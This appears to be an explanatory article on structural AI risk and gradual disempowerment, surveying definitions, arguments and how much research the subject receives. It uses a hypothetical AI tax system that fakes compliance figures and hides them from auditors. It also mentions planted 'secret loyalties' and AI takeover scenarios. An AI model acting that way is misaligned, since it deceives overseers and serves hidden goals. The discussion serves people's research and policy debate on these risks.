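# Why gradual disempowerment and structural AI risk are often called neglected but seldom researched

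## What structural risk and gradual disempowerment are

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that come from incentives, institutions or interactions among many actors, and that could not be prevented by fixing one actor or system. The best-known case is gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, causing a lasting loss of human influence over each without any coordinated seizure of power by machines. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do grave harm and how to prevent it, have warned about structural risks since 2019, usually adding that hardly anyone works on them. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how the two ideas are defined, and people in the field have defined them in several ways.

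### Accidents, misuse and structure

At the start of 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as by forging a video or steering a bomb-carrying drone. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. Remedies then also target that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look earlier in the chain, at how a technology changes the situation in which people make their choices.

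Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the railway. On one well-known reading of the First World War, Europe's interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute that reading, but nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off. They also offered something close to a test. If changing one person's behaviour, or making one engineer more cautious, would leave the danger about the same, the cause is structural.

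AI and its surroundings influence each other. In 2019, the clearest worry about AI's effect on its surroundings concerned nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, so it can retaliate. AI that sifts sensor data might let a rival track submarines and mobile missiles that used to be safe. A government that fears for its arsenal would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive, and any resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this was.

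The environment in which AI is developed can also shape it. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and because a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineering might have prevented the crash, but so might less fear of losing the unit.

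Three years later, people were using the word "structural" more widely and less precisely. Clarke (2022), writing with Jess Whittlestone, tried to clarify it in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They treat structure first of all as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers) is "structural", or how much effort "structural risk" deserves. One can ask only how much incentives contribute to a given danger. This makes it hard to support the claim that structural risk is neglected, since nobody can count the people working on a perspective. Clarke and Whittlestone did allow that a writer could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, provided the writer said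 so and accepted vague boundaries.

They also described two groups of risk that the perspective reveals, both of which overlap with the older categories. The first group is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash or the release of easily abused models under pressure to publish. It also includes scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. The idea of gradual disempowerment grew out of these scenarios. The second group is dangers that are not obviously about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear instability, cheaper surveillance, and markets that tip towards monopoly.

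Clarke later doubted that the category was useful. A reader had complained that the post went too easy on the Uber engineers by describing the crash as partly an accident. Clarke largely agreed, and replied that the idea of structural risk now seemed mostly to add a confusing layer of abstraction. Clarke reasoned that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that it is unclear what "mostly incentives" would mean. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, answered with the grades of fault that lawyers use, which run from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. On that scale the engineers were probably reckless, but the scale grades individuals, and the pressure on these individuals came from the market and company leadership. Krueger did not share Clarke's doubt about the category. In *Why I hate the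 "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) held that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, in the way climate change is.

So within four years the same phrase had meant a way of looking, a vague class of cases, and most of the field's subject matter. The definition at the start of this section is stricter than any of these, and close to the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind. Its drawback is that it excludes the single crash, because that car would probably have stopped if the engineers had left the brake on. It still covers the steady supply of such crashes from an industry under pressure.

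### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and three colleagues, gave the handover stories a systematic form. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. The paper uses "alignment" for this rough fit, a word AI researchers normally use to mean that a machine's aims match what its makers intended. The fit is far from perfect. An introduction to the subject by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, mentions wars and pollution but observes that people have still become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

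The next premise is that both explicit and implicit control maintain the fit between these systems and human interests. Control is explicit when people vote governments out or stop buying a product. It is implicit when it comes from the systems' need for people. A government that depends on taxes benefits when its citizens work, and healthy, educated citizens earn more and rebel less. It also needs clerks to assess the taxes and police to enforce the law, and they can stall or refuse. A firm needs workers and customers. Even a song or an ideology needs people to spread it, which puts some limit on how much it can harm them and still spread.

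The paper's best evidence that this dependence matters, and not just elections and laws, is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of on taxing its people. Such a government can pay its officials and army whether or not ordinary citizens prosper, so it has less reason to bargain with them or invest in them. But it still depends on people in other ways, such as needing soldiers. AI could in principle remove that need as well, which would make the historical cases a mild version of the disempowerment the paper describes. Norway is a counterexample, because it had built a democracy before it found oil and kept it afterward.

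As AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work more cheaply, the systems depend less on people, and the implicit part of their fit with human interests weakens. This can happen without anyone wanting it. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI traders outperform human ones, forcing rivals to copy it. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI advisers and the share price falls. The process would be hard to notice, largely because early adopters succeed. AI may also worsen an existing problem. Companies and ministries already pursue proxies, such as profit or engagement, that only partly match what is good for people. Human employees bring scruples and common sense to this work, while AI systems may follow the instruction more ruthlessly.

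Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and perhaps become much richer than today, but their share of economic influence shrinks. This would hardly feel like a catastrophe to those living through it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormously productive, because their labour earns little and other users outbid them for resources.

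"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that when people lose influence over one system, they can lose influence over others too. The argument needs this premise because people could otherwise use one system to repair another, for example by voting for taxes and regulation if the economy stopped serving them. Money buys political influence, and the state writes the rules for the economy. Culture shapes what voters and consumers want, so a culture produced largely by AI systems could weaken both the wish and the means to resist. If people lose influence over all three together, they cannot use any one of them to repair the others.

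People have historically regained influence by withholding something, above all their labour, but a strike has no effect when nobody needs the workers. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that past some point the loss of influence becomes effectively permanent, and it counts such a loss as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. In the extreme case, people die because the systems that run the world no longer provide for them.

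The argument has several steps, and someone can accept the early ones (that dependence matters, that AI reduces it) without accepting that losses must spread or that they cannot be undone. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, a co-author of the paper wrote that even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI representative, those representatives might still fail to solve important collective action problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. The co-author was not certain of this and left open whether such problems become easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together, which is at least partly an empirical question.

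A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described another way AI could lead slowly to disaster, and readers often confuse the two. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that end humanity or permanently cripple it. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. People concerned with AI ethics already study these disruptions. In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, eroded trust and rights violations make one another worse, while automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before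 2025. Society can then collapse from a shock that a healthier one would have absorbed.

The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires a trigger and ends in breakdown, while gradual disempowerment needs neither. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy may grow quickly throughout and ministries may run better than they do now, but they serve something other than people. Failing power grids and collapsing trust would be warning signs of the danger Kasirzadeh describes, but could be absent during gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) nevertheless groups the two together as "gradual scenarios" and faults both for letting technology push society along unopposed.

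### An automated tax and police service

If a country hands tax collection and policing to AI systems over fifteen years, the same service can go wrong in ways that need quite different remedies.

Most AI safety researchers have focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose developers train an AI tax system to increase compliance, but it learns to increase the recorded compliance figure instead. It invents assessments and hides them from auditors, whose corrections would lower the figure. The fault lies in the system itself, and a better training method, or a test that caught the deception before release, would have prevented the harm.

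Now suppose the service does exactly what its operator, an ambitious minister, tells it to do. The minister orders tax audits of opposition donors, then arrests, then the closure of a court. In a human force, some officers would refuse or at least leak the orders, but the service does neither. The result is extreme power concentration, in which a small group deliberately uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several routes to it, including military systems trained to obey an official rather than the law, and "secret loyalties" that someone plants in a system and that later generations of AI inherit.

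Gradual disempowerment could happen without the faulty system or the ambitious minister. In this case, the service is accurate, lawful and fairly popular. Over the years, most of the revenue comes to depend on a few heavily automated companies, and the treasury stops caring much whether ordinary people have jobs. Power stations do better than schools in budget negotiations because they pay for themselves. Protests put no pressure on the government, since it needs neither the protesters' taxes nor the consent of the police. Parliament still passes the laws, but AI systems draft them and members no longer quite follow them. When a party proposes bringing back human tax inspectors, the finance ministry shows that costs would double and investment would move to a neighbouring country. The country would stay on the same course even if the minister were replaced or a full audit of the software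 found nothing wrong.

Real cases would mix these. Besides coups, the profile of extreme power concentration lists the possibility that governments lose their economic reason to look after voters once AI companies supply most of the revenue, which is very nearly the mechanism of *Gradual Disempowerment*. A note in the profile calls the two risks highly overlapping and separates them by who is left with power. Under extreme power concentration, some people always hold it. Gradual disempowerment includes futures in which nobody does, and it excludes sudden, deliberate grabs. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, added in the forum post *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* that some people in the field see little point in separating takeover by humans from takeover by AI. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an audit for secret loyalties would help a great deal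 against the minister but be almost no help against the prudent finance ministry.

### One name, two meanings

Some writers use "gradual disempowerment" for the specific argument above, in which institutions gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them. Others use it literally for any course of events in which humans lose power slowly, including one where scheming AI systems acquire it bit by bit. The literal reading is natural and will probably persist. But two people who agree that gradual disempowerment is a serious risk may therefore agree about very little, and the apparent broad consensus behind the 2025 argument may come partly from the shared phrase.

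The research literature also uses these terms loosely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines its category "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, as disruptions that build up to a critical event, then illustrates it with a flowchart of an AI-dominated economy based on a gradual disempowerment scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that the concept still lacks a formal framework that would define it clearly, even for military systems alone.

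"Disempowerment" can also refer to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, examines "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions become distorted in a particular situation. Deferring to a chatbot does not count by itself, since someone who defers to good advice may lose nothing. The study treats the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggests that the two could be linked. If teams of people and AI produce work that expresses distorted values, and still outcompete people working alone, then distortions in individual conversations could add up to a drift in the whole economy. This link is a conjecture, because a count of distorted conversations is evidence about individuals and does not show that anyone's influence over an institution has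 changed.

### Neglected, tractable, concrete

The complaint that these risks are neglected uses a term from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Todd argues in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person has the greatest impact on problems that are big, solvable and neglected. A problem is neglected if it receives few people and little money relative to its size, so a hundred researchers may be plenty for a small problem and far too few for a threat to everyone alive. How many people count as working on a problem also depends on how broadly it is defined. For example, governments, courts, universities and civil society groups all work against the concentration of power in general, but 80,000 Hours applies the word "neglected" only to the extreme kind that AI might drive.

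A problem is tractable if one can expect more effort to make measurable progress on it. In principle this is independent of neglect, since a problem may lack researchers because it is hopeless or because nobody has started on it yet. In practice it is hard to know which reason applies. According to the profile of extreme power concentration, so few people have tried anything that it is hard to tell yet what works.

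Concrete research answers a stated question with data, a proof, a model or a documented case, and its answer could have turned out differently. Much good writing on structural risk doesn't fit this definition, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that made the subject prominent. Its published version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. One commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement wanted its scenarios and empirical claims to be more concrete, but named the passage on rentier states as an exception. A few months later, Raymond Douglas, one of its lead authors, described the paper as mostly about how things might go wrong in the opening of *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of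 follow-up work. He expected that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the items in ten to twenty hours.

The imaginary tax service illustrates the difference between stating a concern and doing concrete research on it. The claim that automation may make a state less responsive to its citizens is a concern, and no particular observation would count against it. A researcher could study whether real tax offices that automated their assessments went on to grant fewer appeals than comparable offices that did not, and might find that they granted more.

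## How often the risks are flagged and how much work follows

The claim that structural AI risk is neglected goes back at least to 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents left out causes further back in the chain. A count of the research on structural risk could refute this claim, but few people have made one.

### Who has called the risks neglected

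A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, used that objection to argue for shifting effort to structural risk. Its author was considering a career in AI governance and wrote the post partly to test their aptitude for it. The post argued that people have to understand structural risks well in advance because there is no culprit to stop at the last moment. It added that misuse and misalignment had dominated discussion since at least 2019 and would probably continue to.

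The post's most interesting argument was an analogy with coal. In *The Coal Question*, the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run out of it. Because he assumed this would stop the country's progress, he never asked what would happen if people kept burning more and more fossil fuel, so he didn't consider climate change or petrostates. The post suggested that misalignment might be like the coal shortage, the danger anyone would think of first. The analogy is a rather good account of how clever people overlook things, but it doesn't show how many people are studying the overlooked risks. For the claim that few are, the post mostly relied on earlier writers who had said the same.

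The author proposed copying climate scientists by choosing measurable quantities that might predict trouble, projecting them forward, and searching for vulnerabilities. The post gave some examples, though the author admitted that economists could do better. In reply, one reader pointed to existing work on the "metacrisis" (the common patterns behind several global dangers) and to a simulation study of fragile digital systems. So even in 2023, how neglected the subject looked depended on where one searched.

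Interviews with AI safety researchers, conducted when GPT-4 was the standard example of a language model, show a similar order of priorities. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of those interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the most common story of disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI. Some respondents took a more structural view and worried about instability, extreme inequality, collapsing institutions and "gradual human disempowerment". The idea was therefore circulating, under almost the same name, before the paper that made it prominent was written.

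*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* welcomed that paper, which appeared in January 2025, with relief. The post's writer had been trying to make a version of the argument for a while, "with little success", and was glad finally to have a good paper on it. The post also described all the known options for dealing with the problem as horrible.

80,000 Hours calls gradual disempowerment a potentially very important problem, but says that the best interventions are unclear and labels the depth of its own profile "exploratory". It lists remedies from Kulveit and colleagues, including metrics of human and AI influence, rules requiring human oversight, progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. For now it mainly recommends research, and it suggests that philosophers, historians, economists, sociologists and political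 scientists may be particularly useful alongside people trained in machine learning. It says policy careers would matter more once people understood the threat and its possible solutions better.

The profile also gives reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. Advanced AI might help people solve it, if they avoid the other risks. Systems that are not scheming might be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There may be no good solutions, or the resulting future may be about as good as the alternatives. A reader persuaded by any of these reasons would think the field's small size is about right.

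80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world. Yet it advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because thinking is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. It makes an exception for people well placed to help. The advice may be sensible, but it means that some of the most emphatic claims of neglect come with a recommendation that will keep the number of people working on the problem low if readers follow it.

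Calls for researchers became more direct in 2026. In a forum post, the founder of Formation Research, a small organisation that studies "lock-in" (a bad feature of the world becoming stable for centuries or longer), described gradual disempowerment as highly neglected. A footnote explained that this meant neglected within the AI safety community relative to its importance, not neglected in absolute terms. Most statements of this kind omit that important qualification. The post also advertised for a cofounder and two researchers. People who are recruiting have an interest in calling their problem neglected, though they are also the most likely to know who else works on it.

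By October 2026 the subject had reached a national broadcaster, in a CBS News article titled *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The article imagines a hammer manufacturer who would rather keep the staff but has to replace them with robots once a competitor does. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks robot capabilities, ranked gradual disempowerment first among personal worries and said the mainstream had not yet noticed that AI could take over simply by doing what it is supposed to do and automating everything. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted firms to build in "strategic friction", points at which a person has to stay involved.

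The article is decent evidence that the idea has spread. It also stretches the idea by emphasising decaying skills and weaker critical thinking, whereas Kulveit and colleagues emphasise institutions that no longer need people. One news story cannot show how much the public cares, or whether anyone has started a study.

### What an inventory of the field contains

The most detailed public inventory of technical AI safety research is a yearly review posted on LessWrong. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to the end of November. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, all posts on a specialist forum and a year of social media. They kept roughly 700 of more than 2,000 links and sorted them into research agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda.

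The nearest heading to gradual disempowerment is "Aligning what?". It covers attempts to apply alignment to something other than a single AI agent, such as an institution that uses AI, an economic or cultural system, or the interaction between a person and a machine. The compilers listed 13 outputs under it. They listed 44 for sparse coding, an attempt to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and 57 for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model or provoke it into misbehaving.

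| Heading in the 2025 inventory | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 |
| Sparse coding | 44 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | 34 |
| "Aligning what?" | 13 |
| Evaluations of deception | 13 |
| Evaluations of scheming | 7 |
| Evaluations of chemical and biological weapons knowledge | 6 |
| Evaluations of self-replication | 3 |

The 13 outputs under "Aligning what?" are few compared with the largest headings in the table, but not compared with the smallest, which include scheming and weapons of mass destruction, two topics the field does not ignore. Those headings are small because the compilers divided evaluations into a dozen headings, while institutions, economies and cultures share one. Comparing broader groups is fairer. "Aligning what?" is one of six headings about several agents or several interests, which have 62 outputs between them, while the headings on interpretability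 (the study of what happens inside models) have about 200. Both totals count some items twice, because the compilers allowed an item to appear in more than one place. Much of the first group is also game theory about AI agents, which has no particular bearing on whether people keep their influence.

The inventory's scope is a bigger difficulty. It defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended effects. It leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, resilience and "indirect risk", where one would expect to find most work on structural risk. By its own account, it also generally fails to include early and hard-to-describe work, despite trying, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. If researchers on gradual disempowerment are still working out what to measure, much of their work will be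 memos and unfinished drafts, which the inventory will miss.

The inventory also overcounts research because it includes blog posts as well as papers, so an output under "Aligning what?" may be an essay with no data or proof. Some entries are unreliable. After publication, a representative of one research group complained that a language model had apparently made up the titles listed for the group's three outputs, though the links worked.

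In 2025, a newcomer to technical AI safety could find many times more published work on the internals of models than on the institutions around them. This difference is weak evidence of how many people in think tanks or universities were studying those institutions.

### How many people

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk of extreme AI-driven power concentration, and of even fewer who do so full time. A 2026 forum post that maps the routes to power concentration puts the full-time figure at perhaps a dozen. The two estimates are consistent but not fully independent, since the post links to the 80,000 Hours profile as recommended reading. Neither source lists names that someone could check.

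Both numbers concern power concentration, not gradual disempowerment, though the two problems overlap and the same people often write about both. The 2026 map, for example, treats *Gradual Disempowerment* as part of the discussion of power concentration and starts from the same mechanism. Some of that dozen may therefore be doing research that would count under either name, but someone auditing a model for secret loyalty to its maker would count only under power concentration.

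Nobody seems to have published a headcount for gradual disempowerment itself. The founder of Formation Research came closest, naming the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, which led the original paper, as the only established group studying AI systems in terms of this threat. 80,000 Hours names four organisations: the Prague group, the research institute Forethought, the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Coefficient Giving, which is mainly a funder and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. But it lists them as places where a reader "might be able to do relevant research", so being listed doesn't mean an organisation has anyone working on the problem now.

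A headcount also depends on who qualifies. An economist who studies how automation affects wages probably would not call that work on gradual disempowerment, and would be missing from any list compiled by asking people in AI safety, while someone who has written two forum posts on the subject might well be included. Part-time work makes a headcount even less reliable, because a few dozen people who each give the subject a tenth of their time amount to only a few full-time researchers.

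For comparison, the 2025 inventory gives a guess of more than 500 full-time staff who, "in some sense", work on adjusting trained models so that they behave as intended. Companies would employ many of these people anyway, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Within the AI safety field, probably well under a hundred people work mainly on either power concentration or gradual disempowerment, so a large gap would remain even if these estimates were well off. It is unclear how many of them work on gradual disempowerment, and an estimate of ten would be about as defensible as one of thirty.

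### What experts rank highly

A field might be small because people have considered it and judged other work more valuable, so it helps to know how experts rank the options. For *Expert Survey* (2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its central problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

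Gradual disempowerment was not among the 105. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and "sociotechnical" factors (those that involve society as well as the technology) so that they could compare technical options. It would have been missing anyway, because they had finished piloting the questionnaire in December 2024, and Kulveit and colleagues didn't post their paper until 28 January 2025, while responses were still coming in.

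The closest item was "Methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", which covered things like decentralised governance and a fairer distribution of resources. It was not ranked because the survey excluded any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. The missing score mostly reflects who answered, so it doesn't show that the area is neglected. Every area under fairness, ethics and privacy was excluded for the same reason, though thousands of people do research on privacy. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, spread about evenly over the categories, and asked them to rate only what they knew. Of the 53 who took part, 43 described their background; 84 per cent of those came from machine learning or computer science and 7 per cent from public policy or governance.

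Research on how AI systems affect one another was rated, and it scored well. "Network effects and destabilizing dynamics in agent ecosystems" came 18th, with 4.33 for importance and 3.83 for tractability, and all the areas in its category finished in the top 30. This area is closer to structural risk as defined here, because the harm arises between systems that may each work properly. Its high rank suggests that technical experts do not dismiss a problem just because it involves many actors. However, only six people rated it, and the area that came first overall had three ratings for importance, so one more respondent could have changed the order considerably.

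The survey's definition of importance would be another problem if the survey were repeated with gradual disempowerment on the list. Relative disempowerment need not cause deaths or economic losses, so an expert who considered it a catastrophe might still have to give it a low score. The two-year limit on tractability would also count against research on changes that take decades.

In February 2026, a different group answered a broader question about which dangers should receive more or fewer resources. The organisers of an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field of existential risk asked it beforehand, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), takeover by people using AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The organisers also reported wide agreement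 that dangers from AI that does what its operators want, such as authoritarian entrenchment, deserved far more attention than they were getting.

This is good evidence that at least one influential circle regards power concentration as underfunded, but weaker evidence about experts in general. In the comments, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them widely read memos promoting this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed several schools of thought that were unevenly represented at the meeting. The commenter claimed membership of one of them, on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, and called it not very well defined. The question also asked where additional resources should go, so someone who voted for a problem may think it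 is underfunded, or may expect the others to have enough resources already.

### Space in the *International AI Safety Report*

Governments get much of their understanding of the research from the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The chapter on risks has eight pages on loss of control, but a footnote limits them to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. The report excludes the "passive" kind, in which widespread adoption erodes human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions of society, but notes that a later section partly discusses similar scenarios.

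That later section, on human autonomy, runs to seven pages, nearly all of them about individuals. It describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without help after three months of working with AI. In another experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. The section also covers emotional dependence on chatbots. Only a few sentences near the end discuss society as a whole. Weaker decision-making skills might leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and disruptions to individuals might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they crossed some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities highly speculative and say that researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such combined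 effects.

Page counts for the same document can therefore differ widely, depending on what is included. The part headed "systemic risks", made up of the autonomy section and another on jobs, fills 12 of the chapter's 52 pages, but the passages that deal directly with a lasting loss of human influence over institutions would fit on one page.

The report's writing group almost certainly knew of the idea, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Rose Hadshar. A more likely explanation for the short treatment is that the report was meant to summarise evidence, and there was little to summarise. If so, the short treatment results from the shortage of studies and should not count as separate evidence of it. It may still prolong the shortage, because officials who take their priorities from the report will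 find seven pages on individual autonomy and a footnote on the passive loss of control.

### Citing the idea and investigating it

Citthe number of citations is the easiest measure to collect but probably the least informative. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, listed 49 citations of *Gradual Disempowerment* in April 2026, about fifteen months after its release, and marked two of them as influential. The count is rough because the site collects its data from elsewhere, and a citation index may list the conference version, which Kulveit and colleagues published under a different title, as a separate work. Much of the discussion also takes place on forums, which citation indexes usually don't cover.

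Even an exact count of papers that engage with the idea would include some that don't measure whether an economy, a state or a culture is becoming less responsive to people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* use the concept without testing whether the process happens, and the data in *Who's in Charge?* concern individuals, not institutions.

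A search for the phrase "gradual disempowerment" could also easily miss relevant research, because economists can study the subject without needing the term. In their section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues summarise national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, along with others that found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. These results are direct evidence on whether institutions are coming to depend less on human labour, and they could have come out differently.

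## The view that researchers lack a method

One explanation for the shortage of studies is that nobody knows how to measure people's influence over an economy or a state. Statistical offices count how many young workers have jobs, but none measures this influence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, came close to this view in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought work on gradual disempowerment was even further short of the investment it needed than ordinary research on AI takeover, but also "way harder to make progress on". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a sceptic calling it the hardest social science possible, because people barely know why they have the governments they have, let alone what governments would become once the basic conditions changed. Duvenaud said he had had exactly the same thought.

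### One society and no control group

Researchers can test what part of a language model does by switching it off, running the model a thousand more times and comparing the answers. They can't test gradual disempowerment this way, because it would happen to a whole society, which can't be rerun. They can study one part of a society, such as a single tax office, but the argument is largely about how the parts affect each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence over one system to spread to the others. A tax office that stopped responding to taxpayers while parliament and the newspapers still worked would be poor evidence for this, since parliament might fix the problem the following year.

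Comparing countries is the obvious substitute for an experiment. Economists often learn about a policy by comparing places that adopt it early with similar places that adopt it late. The early adopters of AI will probably be richer and better governed to begin with, but this is a familiar problem that researchers can partly correct for. A worse problem is that, if the theory is right, competition will affect the late adopters too. Suppose one country keeps its human tax inspectors and loses investment to a neighbour that replaces its own with AI. That loss is also an effect of AI, so the country can't show what would have happened without AI.

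Other fields face similar obstacles. Climate scientists have only one planet to study and macroeconomists have only a handful of depressions, but both still do research using models, past episodes and imperfect comparisons. Such obstacles should make research slow and contentious, but they explain less well why there is so little of it.

### Harm that has yet to happen

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does most of its damage once institutions no longer need people, and institutions still need people today. Duvenaud compared our situation to that of a turkey on a farm, whose meals are equally consistent with a farmer who means well and one who is fattening it. He expects AI to make goods cheaper and politicians more effective at first, but someone who thought the worry was mistaken would expect the same.

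The claim that the loss would be permanent is even harder to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation might fail, rates effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). But it counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Because a score near 0 describes agency only at the time of measurement, a researcher would still have to show that people had no realistic way to recover it.

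Forecasters have tried to find earlier signs of trouble. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. The median pair's forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers expected one of the best questions to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or roughly 5 per cent. Even a very good set of near-term indicators might therefore do little to bring optimists and pessimists closer together.

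The harms of misaligned AI also lie in the future, yet hundreds of people study them. They work on stand-ins, such as a model that one team trains to deceive so that another can practise catching it. A distant harm therefore can't by itself explain why so many fewer people research gradual disempowerment and structural risk, unless stand-ins are much harder to find for a society than for a model.

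Duvenaud is helping to build one possible stand-in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Duvenaud had explained in the interview how such a model could be used. A researcher asks it about 1940 and checks how much probability it gives to headlines that really appeared. The researcher adjusts the questioning method until the forecasts improve, then uses it to ask a model trained up to 2025 about 2035. The exercise would at least show which kinds of social change are predictable.

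However, later knowledge leaks into the training text, as when a document filed under the 1930s mentions genetic engineering. The questions can leak information too, because people would ask whether Lithuania will invade Canada only if something had happened to suggest it. A model can therefore learn to answer yes to any question. Asking for free-text answers avoids this, but the score may then depend on whether the model guessed a president's nickname.

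Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes an early result that the model's measured surprise was higher for events after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. A larger model might do better. Even so, the method would rely on evidence from decades in which nearly every powerful state needed workers and soldiers, and the worry is about what happens when states stop needing them.

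### What would count as influence

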